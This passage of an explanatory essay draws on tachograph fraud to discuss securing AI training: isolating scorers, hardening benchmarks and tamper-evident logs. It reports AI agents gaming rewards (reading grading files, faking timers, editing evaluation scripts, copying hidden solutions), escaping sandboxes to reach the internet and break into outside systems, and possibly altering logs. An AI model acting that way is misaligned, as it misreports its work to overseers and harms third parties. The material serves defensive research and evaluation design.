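$$D_K\big(E_K(x')\big) = x'$$

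The reading decrypts correctly but is false, because the attack altered the input and encryption protected only the transmission. The EU banned devices used for such attacks in 2009. From 2012 it also required new vehicles to have a second motion sensor, so that the unit could compare two sources and a fraudster would have to make both agree.

Workshop cards created another weakness. Mechanics need them to calibrate tachographs and to pair a vehicle unit with a new sensor, but the cards can also be used to destroy evidence. In Anderson's example, setting a unit's clock back by two days makes the entries for those days unreadable. Britain checks mechanics' criminal records before issuing cards, but the owners of convicted firms have set up new companies.

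The design required a permanent log entry whenever a workshop re-paired a sensor. But one model used the same code for this event as for a power cut, so an inspector could not tell whether someone had replaced the sensor or the power had simply failed.

### Smart tachographs and the evidence since 2020

Since June 2019, the EU has required *smart tachographs* in newly registered trucks. They record the truck's position by satellite at the start and end of each trip, and every three hours on longer ones. Police can read some of the data by radio while the truck is moving. A second version, required in new vehicles since August 2023, also records border crossings.

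In PlutonLogistics' interview *Driving with Another Driver's Card Remains a Very "Popular" Offense*, Frederic Martin, who coordinates the Belgian police's work on tachograph manipulation, says that offenders moved over about 15 years from magnets to altered sensors and then to altered software. In 2020, police stopped a group that supplied such software, and the investigation uncovered thousands of affected trucks across Europe. Officers have since found altered hardware in smart tachographs too. Martin thinks that new models are more secure than old ones and that compulsory replacement has removed many manipulated units, but he gives no figures.

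Drivers still commit the old procedural offences alongside the technical ones. In November 2026, Danish police fined a truck driver about €14,500 for having an illegal tachograph and making sixteen trips without inserting a driver card (Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026)).

The best statistics cover all generations of tachograph together. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) reports that manipulation and misuse made up 6% of the offences that EU countries found at the roadside in 2021–22, up from 4% in 2019–20. Fraud may not have increased, however. The share was 35% in the Netherlands and 39% in Malta, and differences that large probably depend as much on what inspectors look for as on how drivers behave. Meanwhile, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs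 fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for analysing them fell by about a third.

### What changed when Britain fined drivers at the roadside

Before March 2018, British examiners could fine a driver at the roadside only for offences that were still going on or had happened that day. For anything older, they had to go to court, and foreign drivers often didn't turn up. The law then changed to allow on-the-spot fines for offences in the previous 28 days, up to £300 each for as many as five. Anderson's textbook describes a near-tenfold increase in fines. The figures in DVSA's *Historical drivers' hours offences* (2019), from the agency that carries out the checks, show a smaller but still large rise:

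| | Year before | Year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside checks of drivers' hours | 80,418 | 73,147 | 0.9 |
| Fines | 4,236 | 19,723 | 4.7 |
| Total value | £478,400 | £3,653,450 | 7.6 |
| Fines per 100 checks | 5.3 | 27.0 | 5.1 |

The same tachographs had already been recording these offences before the law changed. The new law let examiners act on them with little effort.

The figures are weaker evidence about tampering. They count drivers' hours offences, and DVSA's *Drivers' hours* notes that examiners could already issue fines for ongoing manipulation of records. Some of the new fines may have replaced court cases. A rise in fines also doesn't show that drivers behaved better. Bulgaria told the European Commission that higher penalties had reduced offences, but the Commission's account includes no numbers.

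The experienced enforcement officers Anderson consulted in 1998 thought enforcement priorities mattered more than better seals or cryptography, which seems plausible for a fraud that was mostly procedural. But hardware still matters, because the move to electrical pulses produced ten times as many convictions for tampering with the supply. Penalties don't always work either. Trans.info reported a German case in which a manipulated truck registered as stationary while moving, which switched off its anti-lock brakes and stability control. The company received a €30,000 penalty, and police said they had already caught it doing the same thing in July.

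### Tests for an AI training system

An AI engineer can test whether attacks bypass a protected part by falsifying its input and leaving the protection intact. For example, if a scorer signs every reward, a tester could give it doctored test outputs and count how many false rewards reach the trainer with valid signatures. If most of them do, a stronger signature won't help, just as a stronger cipher wouldn't have helped the gearbox sensor.

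For a scorer, the equivalent of a voltage drop is running out of memory, losing its network connection or stopping halfway through. The tester should cause each of these faults and check what reward arrives. A harness that treats a missing result as a pass has the same kind of bug as the meters in Soweto. The tester can also resend the trainer an old reward, alternate between two old rewards, and send a reward from a different episode. Deriving a separate signing key from each episode's number, as STS does for each meter, would make rewards from other episodes easier to reject, but it would not stop a reward from counting twice within its own episode.

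Workshop cards suggest a way to test administrators' accounts. The tester plants a record of a violation, then uses each account that can set a clock, replace a component or restore a backup to try to remove the record or make it unreadable. The log should also distinguish a replaced scorer from a lost connection.

A developer can test enforcement by planting known violations among ordinary episodes and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The catch rates also help correct the bias in the tachograph survey. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted attempts to edit a test but only 10% of planted attempts to fake its output. If they then find 40 real cases of editing and 5 of faking, the best estimate is 50 of each, as long as the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The developer should also measure how often someone withdraws the reward for a detected violation before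 the trainer uses it. If that rarely happens, faster review may prevent more false rewards than another layer of isolation around the scorer.

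## Keeping the scorer and the answers out of the learner's reach

A scorer doesn't usually have to stay within reach of the party it measures, as a household's electricity meter does. A coding agent's work is a set of files, so the developer can copy them to another machine and score them there, with tests and answers the agent has never had access to.

### Scoring in a second sandbox

Harbor (2026), a framework for running agents on tasks, has offered this arrangement since May. The author of a task lists the files that should cross from the agent's sandbox to the scorer's, and everything else stays behind. An episode then has five steps:

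1. The harness creates a sandbox for the agent. It contains the task description and the input files, but not the tests or the answers.
2. The agent works there until it finishes or runs out of time.
3. The harness copies the listed files out of the sandbox.
4. The harness starts a second sandbox from a stored image that the agent has never touched. This contains a clean copy of the scorer and the *held-out* answers, meaning answers that the agent never sees.
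5. The scorer checks the copied files, and the harness sends the result to the trainer.

The developer has to trust something different at each step, and something can still go wrong at each one.

| Step | What the developer has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the agent's sandbox | The harness, and whoever chose the input files | Someone leaves an answer among the inputs |
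| The agent's work | The walls of the sandbox, but nothing inside them | The agent gets out, or finds the answers online |
| Copying the files | The copying program and the list of files | A listed file carries something that misleads the scorer |
| Scoring | The stored image, the scorer and the answers | The scorer runs the agent's code, which interferes with it |
| Sending the result | The harness and its link to the trainer | Another program replaces or repeats a result |

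*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight commands. o3 instead found a file of grading data next to its inputs and copied the identifiers from it in two commands. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the work honestly.

The scoring step is harder to protect, because the agent often submits a program that the scorer has to run. In KernelBench, a benchmark of fast code for graphics processors, the scorer measures speed with a standard Python timing function. Zhong, Segal and colleagues explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) that a submission running in the same process can replace this function with one that always returns zero, which makes the code look infinitely fast. A second sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the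 attack is part of the submission. The scorer could measure the time from a separate process that the submission can't modify. Keeping held-out answers in a separate process also helps, since a submission that shares a process with them may be able to read them.

A live connection between the two environments adds another risk, and OpenAI found an example when it reviewed some of its training runs in 2026. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs. It exploited a flaw in this set-up to access the original, copied it into its submission and received the reward. Copying files across once, after the agent has stopped, is less flexible but leaves the agent no connection to exploit.

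Some of what an agent produces can't be copied to a second sandbox. According to Harbor, its scorer gets only the copied files, not the programs that were running when the agent finished. That is a problem for a task that Zhong and colleagues examined, which asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. The scorer accepted the output because it used the agent's copy of that program. A clean copy would stop this trick, but the scorer would still have to run it on a system that the agent had configured.

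### What happens when only one side is locked

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested whether protecting only the scorer or only the test data is enough. Their agents edited the code of a machine-learning project to raise its score on a test. The three projects predicted credit risk from tables, classified small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (SST-2). The agents used two language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion).

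The experiment covers two attacks. In *evaluator tampering*, the agent changes the script that computes or reports the score. In *train/test leakage*, the training code reads the held-out test data, so the model has already seen the questions when it is tested. These correspond roughly to grader gaming and solution contamination, both of which CAISI found in its own evaluations.

Each episode ran in a fresh workspace under one of four protection regimes. With no protection, the agent could edit the evaluation script and the training code could read the test data. With the scorer locked, the agent could still edit its copy of the script, but the score came from a clean copy outside the workspace. With the test data locked, trying to read it during training produced an error, but the agent could still edit the evaluation script. The fourth regime combined both locks.

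The software classified each episode by checking whether the evaluation script's hash had changed, which files the training code had opened, and whether the reported score matched a reference score. A score mismatch alone did not count as cheating.

Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks, 40 per project, which makes 120 episodes for each regime and model. The success rates were the same for both models:

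| Protection | Evaluator tampering | Train/test leakage | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Locking one side did nothing to protect the other. With both locked, 0 of 120 episodes succeeded. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of 3%, from a formula that for zero successes in $n$ episodes reduces to

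$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{120+1.96^2} \approx 0.031$$

This limit on the success rate applies only to repetitions of the same scripts, not to attacks that nobody scripted. The agreement between the two models also means little, because the scripts carried out the attacks.

As a control, Atinafu and Cohen ran an agent that changed nothing. The software never flagged it for cheating, but the reported score still differed from the reference in 7 of 120 unprotected episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, so a mismatch shouldn't count as proof of cheating.

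They then ran two designs of unscripted agent, with 240 episodes for each regime and model. The agents were told to improve the score but were never told to cheat. They tried to alter the scorer in half of the episodes, and succeeded in half of the episodes where it was unlocked and in none where it was locked. The software logged no attempts to read the test data.

The rate of one half is suspicious. The paper gives it as 0.5 for both models. If each episode had an independent 50% chance of tampering, the probability of exactly 120 cases in 240 would be

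$$\binom{240}{120}\,2^{-240} \approx 0.05$$

and both models would hit it only about 0.3% of the time. A simpler explanation is that one agent design always changed the evaluation script and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen report only the pooled rate, so readers can't check this, and the figure could also be rounded. But if the explanation is right, "half" describes the choice of two designs and says little about how often agents in general would tamper.

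The definition of an attempt is also broad and covers any change to the evaluation script, which a small model might make by accident. Some of the changes were harmful, though, since reported scores were often well above the reference scores when the scorer was unlocked.

Locking the scorer raised the median running time by about 25–31% with the unscripted agents. With the agent that changed nothing, locking both the scorer and the test data added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the unscripted agents' extra rounds of evaluation, each of which triggers more checks. Locking only the test data added a few percent.

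Both models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment excludes attacks on the operating system. The file monitor also runs inside the Python process, so it can miss files opened by programs that the process starts. A capable agent might get around it that way, which is a reason to keep test data outside the agent's sandbox rather than rely on a rule against reading it.

### How much hardening reduces cheating

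Thaman's benchmark covers stronger models, though all 13 date from 2024 or 2025. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks involve building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. The ordinary version of each task follows common practice, with grading scripts and other revealing files in places where the agent can read them. Thaman then *hardened* the tasks, meaning made them more difficult to cheat on, with four measures:

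| Measures in place | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through from step to step | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent really performed each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Scorer outside the sandbox, strict input format, write-protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

No single measure removed even half of the cheating, but together they removed 88%. If each had removed its share independently of the others, the remaining rate would have been

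$$6.5\% \times \frac{5.2}{6.5} \times \frac{4.4}{6.5} \times \frac{4.1}{6.5} \times \frac{3.8}{6.5} \approx 1.3\%$$

The actual rate was a little lower, so the measures seem to cover different kinds of cheating fairly well. (The 6.5% starting point is above the 4.6% average of Thaman's rates for individual models, perhaps because it includes harder tasks.)

Hardening lowered the success rate only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This is encouraging because a run in the ordinary version could count as successful even if the agent had copied the answer, so most agents that lost a shortcut must have been able to do the work without it.

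The lower cheating rate doesn't mean that the models had become more honest, because an agent can't read a file that is no longer there. Thaman found that cheating rose when the tasks became harder to do honestly but the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second increase is too small to be significant by itself, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks.

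Hidden scoring may itself encourage cheating. When Thaman chained steps, the cheating rate jumped at chains of five, and the fifth step is the first whose result depends on data the agent can't see. Thaman interprets this to mean that shortcuts become more attractive when agents can't check their own work. If so, a developer who hides the answers should expect more attempts to get around the scorer and should protect it accordingly.

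*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) helps to show what hidden tests can catch, though it doesn't compare hardened and unhardened tasks. The researchers gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems in a folder with an editable test script and most of the test cases. They held back 30% of the cases for each problem, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents.

OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI together produced 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and three were partial methods that happened to work on the visible cases. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so hidden tests raise some false alarms. Three other partial methods, all from Claude Code, passed the hidden tests too. Keeping the tests secret didn't help there because they were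 too weak. A language model that read the solutions was better than the hidden tests at finding the cheating.

The agents cheated much more often when the tests were faulty. They wrote the expected answers into their code, or read them from the test file, on 0% to 2.1% of the 145 clear problems, but on 22% to 44% of the nine ambiguous problems, whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The higher range represents only two to four problems per agent, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that repairing faulty tests could prevent a good deal of cheating.

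Finding every weakness by hand takes a long time. Zhong and colleagues told strong models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%) without seeing the scorer's code. The researchers then automated the repairs with three agents. A *hacker* tries to pass without doing the task, a *fixer* changes the scorer to block whatever worked, and a *solver* checks that an honest solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or reaches a limit. The researchers used a weak model as the hacker and let it read the scorer's code to compensate.

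On KernelBench, this cut the success rate of previously published exploits from 62% to 0%, and that of new attacks by a stronger model from 76% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, the success rate of published exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and that of new attacks from 39% to 17%. The results probably differ because KernelBench's tasks all share one scorer, so a repair for one task protects the rest, while most of Terminal Bench's weaknesses are specific to individual tasks. Developers who can score many tasks with the same code should probably do so, and focus on protecting that code.

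The solver matters because an overzealous repair makes the scorer reject legitimate solutions instead of accepting cheats. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved money by checking repairs against a single reference solution instead of a solver. The fixer then blocked a legitimate compilation method that the reference solution didn't happen to use.

Telling agents not to cheat takes less work than removing the answers, but it is a poor substitute because it leaves the opportunity in place. The evidence on how well such instructions work is mixed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers agents optional shortcuts in data-analysis tasks. Agents took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. OpenAI had more success in preliminary experiments on a different behaviour, compromising computer systems outside the task. Its models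 did this over 100 times less often with a commercial product's system prompt and harness than with the plainer ones it uses in research.

### Answers on the internet

A developer that hides its own copy of the answers may not control other copies. Many benchmark tasks come from public software projects, whose later versions contain the solution. Rogero recounts an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at one such benchmark. An auditor model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

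Blocking individual websites may not be enough. Rogero describes agents that look for another source when they lose one, moving from published papers to code repositories and then to copies on other sites. Cutting off the network entirely is more reliable, but agents often need to install software packages. If the service that supplies those packages can reach the internet, the agent may be able to reach it through that service.

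In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an isolated cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet through a supporting service and broke into outside systems to look for solutions to their tasks. These systems included those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had let the evaluation continue after an earlier alert.

### How OpenAI redesigned its isolation

OpenAI's new design assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload (a running job, such as one agent's episode), service or machine. It is meant to keep the remaining protections working when that happens.

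Two separate layers of network control restrict where a workload can send data. One surrounds the sandbox, and the other covers the whole *cluster*, the group of connected computers on which the sandboxes run. The restrictions also cover indirect routes, because a workload that can reach a service with internet access may be able to reach the internet through it, and a check of the workload's direct connections would miss this. OpenAI now prohibits direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, and lets them use a service that supplies stored web content only where a particular job needs it.

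Two layers help much less if the same fault can defeat both. The probability that an attacker gets through is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails})$$

Suppose two layers each fail against 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against 0.01% of attacks. But if the layers share an administrator's account, and an attacker who defeats the first layer obtains that account half the time, both fail against at least 0.5%, which is 50 times as many. This is why OpenAI's report calls for controls that are independent as well as overlapping.

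High-risk or untrusted code from a model must also run in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. OpenAI previously used containers, which are lighter and usually share the core of the host's operating system. A flaw in that core can let a program inside a container take control of the host. To do the same from a virtual machine, a program normally has to exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the computer, which exposes less to attack.

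OpenAI gives supporting services the same scrutiny as the sandboxes. It is isolating, restricting or replacing each one that high-risk workloads can still reach, and it removed the service involved in the July incident from that research environment. Tachographs had a similar problem, since a strong seal on the instrument was of little use if the driver could cut the power supply. A list of everything an agent can contact should therefore include package servers, shared storage and caches, even if their designers never considered them part of the security boundary.

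No workload should be able to change the limits on its own network access. In OpenAI's design, network gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls stop workloads and compromised services from editing the rules or opening new routes. The switch inside the sealed housing of OIML's electricity meter serves the same purpose. For a training run, the people and programs that can change the network rules should use accounts that no agent or supporting service can get into.

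The last part of the redesign is continuous testing. Research environments change constantly, and OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap in a boundary. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that use its own models to attack the boundaries regularly, and it wants them to test services and configurations as well as individual programs. The hacker in Zhong and colleagues' experiment tests scorers in a similar way.

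These measures substantially delayed training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened and tested its environments and expanded monitoring. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

In October, OpenAI went further and ended internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). Some outside experts had already suggested stricter separation, saying that the most capable models may need *air-gapped* testing, with no connection to outside networks, according to Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

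Early test results are a reason for caution about relying on any single barrier. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how its testing agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results show that strong models can defeat protections that specialists have just strengthened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and that it was also monitoring models across most of their uses.

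Developers can also give agents less reason to attack the boundary. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the July incident, despite many attempts, and some may be impossible. These tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another through the supporting service. OpenAI considers them a significant reason its models probed the sandbox. As with *EvilGenie*'s ambiguous problems, removing impossible tasks before a run may prevent many of the attempts that the isolation would otherwise have to stop.

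## Logs that show when they have been altered

When isolation fails, developers rely on logs to find out what happened. An agent that has escaped its sandbox may be able to change those logs, and so might an engineer whose mistake caused the incident or a company that wants an evaluation to look better than it was. Cryptography can't stop them from editing a file, but it can make the edit detectable, much as an event counter reveals changes to a shop scale.

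### Chaining the entries

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the data's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who keeps a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

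A log keeps growing, and hashing the whole file after every entry would be slow. In a *hash chain*, the recorder instead puts the previous hash into each new entry and hashes the two together:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on every earlier entry. A log of three entries from a coding agent might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

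| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the tests: 3 failed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Edited the test file | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | Ran the tests: 0 failed | b04a | 52d9 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Edited the source code", so that the agent seems to have fixed the bug. The hash of entry 2 becomes e6f3, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b04a. A program that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

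The forger can repair the chain by putting e6f3 into entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from 52d9 to, say, 19c7. The forged log is now consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of 52d9 can tell that it is false. Protecting the latest hash is therefore enough to protect the whole log.

### Proving a single entry

A chain is inconvenient for a developer who wants to show an outsider one entry out of thousands, because the outsider has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. A *Merkle tree* gives a much shorter proof. The recorder hashes each entry in a batch separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the *root*. With $a_i = H(e_i)$, the root of a batch of four entries is

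$$M = H\big(H(a_1 \parallel a_2) \parallel H(a_3 \parallel a_4)\big)$$

To prove that entry 3 is in the batch, the developer gives the outsider entry 3, the hash $a_4$, and the combined hash $H(a_1 \parallel a_2)$. The outsider hashes entry 3 to get $a_3$, combines it with $a_4$, combines the result with $H(a_1 \parallel a_2)$, and compares the answer with the root. The outsider never sees entries 1, 2 and 4, which helps when they contain trade secrets.

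A proof for a batch of $N$ entries needs about $\log_2 N$ hashes, rounded up, or 7 for 100 entries and 20 for a million.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a way to store a log as a tree so that auditors can check it without trusting its keeper. Auditors can require the keeper to prove that an entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw earlier. Without the second proof, the keeper could replace the whole log between audits undetected. Crosby and Wallach measured a throughput of more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second.

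### Putting the root out of reach

Anyone who can rewrite the log can also rebuild the tree, so the root must be kept where they can't change it. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addressed a similar problem by proposing ways to stop people from backdating a document even if the timestamping service colluded with them.

A follow-up paper, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992), explains that to prove a document existed *before* some moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that other people can observe, such as the printing of its hash in a newspaper. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020). *Our Technology*, a page on Surety's website, describes publishing a weekly summary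 hash in the *New York Times*. A forger who wanted to change an old document would also have to change the newspaper's printed copies in libraries.

To prove that a document was created *after* a given moment, its author must include something that nobody could have predicted before then. An AI developer could put that day's closing share prices in the first entry of an evaluation log and publish the root when the evaluation ends. The developer could not then have prepared the finished log in advance, and any edit made after the root was published would be detectable.

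### Keys that protect earlier entries

Even with a root published every minute, an intruder who takes over the logging machine can rewrite any entry recorded since the last root. The simplest solution is to send every entry to a safe machine immediately. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method for machines whose connections are too unreliable for this.

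The logging machine and a trusted machine begin with the same secret key, $A_0$. For each entry $j$, the logging machine then does three things:

1. It extends the hash chain to a new value, $Y_j$.
2. It computes an authentication code, $Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$. This is a checksum that nobody can compute without the key $A_j$.
3. It replaces the key with a hash of itself, $A_{j+1} = H(\text{“Increment Hash”}, A_j)$, and erases the old key.

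Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 500. The machine now holds only $A_{501}$, and nobody can run a hash function backwards to get $A_{500}$ or any earlier key. The intruder can write whatever they like from entry 501 onwards, but can't create valid replacements for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still knows $A_0$, so it can work out every key and check every code.

This property is called *forward security*. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) treats it more generally, with audit logs as one application.

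If the intruder gets in before the machine has erased the key for the latest entry, that entry isn't protected. The intruder can also delete entries, which, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, no cryptographic method can prevent. The trusted machine will detect the missing entries the next time it receives the log, but it can't recover them.

Anyone who knows $A_0$ can forge entries as well as check them. When the developer has a stake in what the log shows, an outside evaluator therefore has little reason to accept a log that the developer checked with its own key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to let people verify a log without being able to forge entries.

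### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) presents a recorder for AI agents that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and published roots. The recorder makes an entry for each action, such as running a command or asking for approval. The entry covers what the model proposed, which automatic rules assessed the proposal, whether a person approved it, what ran, and what changed as a result. It also identifies the agent's sources of information, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the work. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because AI providers may forbid customers to log it.

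The recorder closes a batch after a set number of events and links the batch's Merkle root $M_t$ to the one before:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

It then publishes $R_t$ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. If someone later deletes a whole batch, the next published root no longer matches the remaining log.

The threat model assumes that an attacker takes over the agent's machine at some moment and then tries to falsify the record of what happened earlier. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four attacks. The attacker could *edit* an entry, *delete* one, *reorder* two, or *fork* the log. In a fork, the attacker makes two versions that share a beginning and then diverge, and shows them to different people. The researchers tried each attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

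| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All, with published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed one of ten edits and one of ten deletions because those changes were to the last entry, and no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees detected both changes because the recorder had stored a hash of that entry when it closed the batch. Both versions of a forked log are internally consistent, so the fork could only be detected by comparing them with a root published earlier.

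These rates follow almost directly from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly. Nobody tried to steal the recorder's keys or exploit a bug in its software. An attacker who cuts off the end of the log before a root is published will go undetected unless another copy exists elsewhere.

The recorder takes a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A plain log takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the extra cost is only about half of the total. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the totals are:

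| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published roots | 100,000 ÷ 100 | 1,000 |
| Hashes in a proof | $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$, rounded up | 7 |
| Size of a proof | 7 × 32 bytes | 224 bytes |
| Storage | 100,000 × 512 bytes | about 51 MB |
| Recording time | 100,000 × 48 microseconds | 4.8 seconds |

A proof also needs the previous published root, which adds 32 bytes. The recording time excludes closing the 1,000 batches. Each closing takes about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction, so closing them all adds about 30 seconds unless it happens in the background. Even 35 seconds is very little for 100,000 events, which would take nearly 28 hours to occur at one per second.

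Storage use could be higher in practice. Most of the test events were synthetic, and a coding agent's commands can return far more than 512 bytes of output. But a plain log would have to store that output too.

Publishing the 1,000 roots costs about $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. On Ethereum itself, the same roots would cost $6,885.

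Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer events exposed. At one event per second, batches of 10 cost $22.95 on the layer-2 network and leave at most about 10 seconds of activity unpublished, while batches of 1,000 cost $0.23 and leave up to almost 17 minutes unpublished. In a training run, the developer could close and check each batch just before the trainer uses the rewards in it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also found that their log was easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for a particular rule check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search by field in the new log returned only the relevant one. This improvement comes from organising the entries well, which a developer could do without cryptography.

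### Where to keep the roots

A developer doesn't have to use a blockchain. The main alternatives differ in whom the person checking the log has to trust:

| Method | How it works | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The device accepts new data but can't overwrite old data | The device, and whoever operates it |
| Timestamping service | A company or agency signs the root together with the time | The service |
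| Transparency log | An operator adds the root to a public Merkle tree, and auditors check that the tree only grows | The operator, or the auditors who check it |
| Public blockchain | Many computers keep copies of the root | That the network keeps running and doesn't reverse old entries |

Of these, only write-once storage can keep the log itself from being deleted, if the developer stores the entries on it as well as the roots. But Crosby and Wallach note that its security depends on the device working correctly. An outsider also has to take the operator's word that the device is the original one.

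Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a hash chain with write-once storage for internal audits, and a transparency log or timestamping service when the parties have agreed on one in advance. They consider a blockchain worthwhile when the parties have no intermediary they both trust, for example when one company's agent delegates a task to another's and the companies later disagree about who authorised it. They base these recommendations on argument and didn't test the alternatives against their own system.

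Most AI developers probably don't need a blockchain for this. A developer that shares evaluation results with AISI could send AISI each batch's root when the batch closes. AISI would need to store only 32 bytes per batch, and it could detect whether the developer later changed the log.

Schneier and Kelsey also describe a variant in which two logging machines regularly exchange the latest values of their hash chains, and each records the other's value in its own log. A developer with thousands of sandboxes could do this with almost no overhead. Anyone altering an old log would then have to alter many others to avoid detection.

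All of these methods protect the root, but the developer also has to keep the log. If the entries disappear, the root proves only that a log once existed. A developer could also delay publishing a root while it rewrites the entries. Or it could keep several versions of a log, publish a root for each, and later reveal the most flattering version. Bindschaedler and colleagues address the use of multiple versions by having each recorder announce its identity in advance and accepting only the first root it publishes for a batch. Delays are harder to address because someone outside has to watch for late roots.

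Legal requirements are weaker for AI logs than for the audit trails in meters. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't require the records to be cryptographically protected. But experts have begun to treat good records as a basic safeguard. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

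### Who writes the log

These methods protect entries only after the recorder has written them. If an entry is false from the start, the recorder will chain it, hash it and publish its root like any other. Similarly, a tachograph sensor inside a fake gearbox sent encrypted pulses that were false from the start. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder might log a fake attack hours after the real one, which would mislead investigators about when the machine stopped being trustworthy.

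Missing events are just as hard to detect. A hash chain breaks if someone removes an entry, but an event that was never recorded leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system, and an action that bypasses the recorder won't appear in the log.

The most important choice is therefore who writes the log. For example, when an agent runs a project's tests and gets back "all tests passed", a developer could record this in at least three places.

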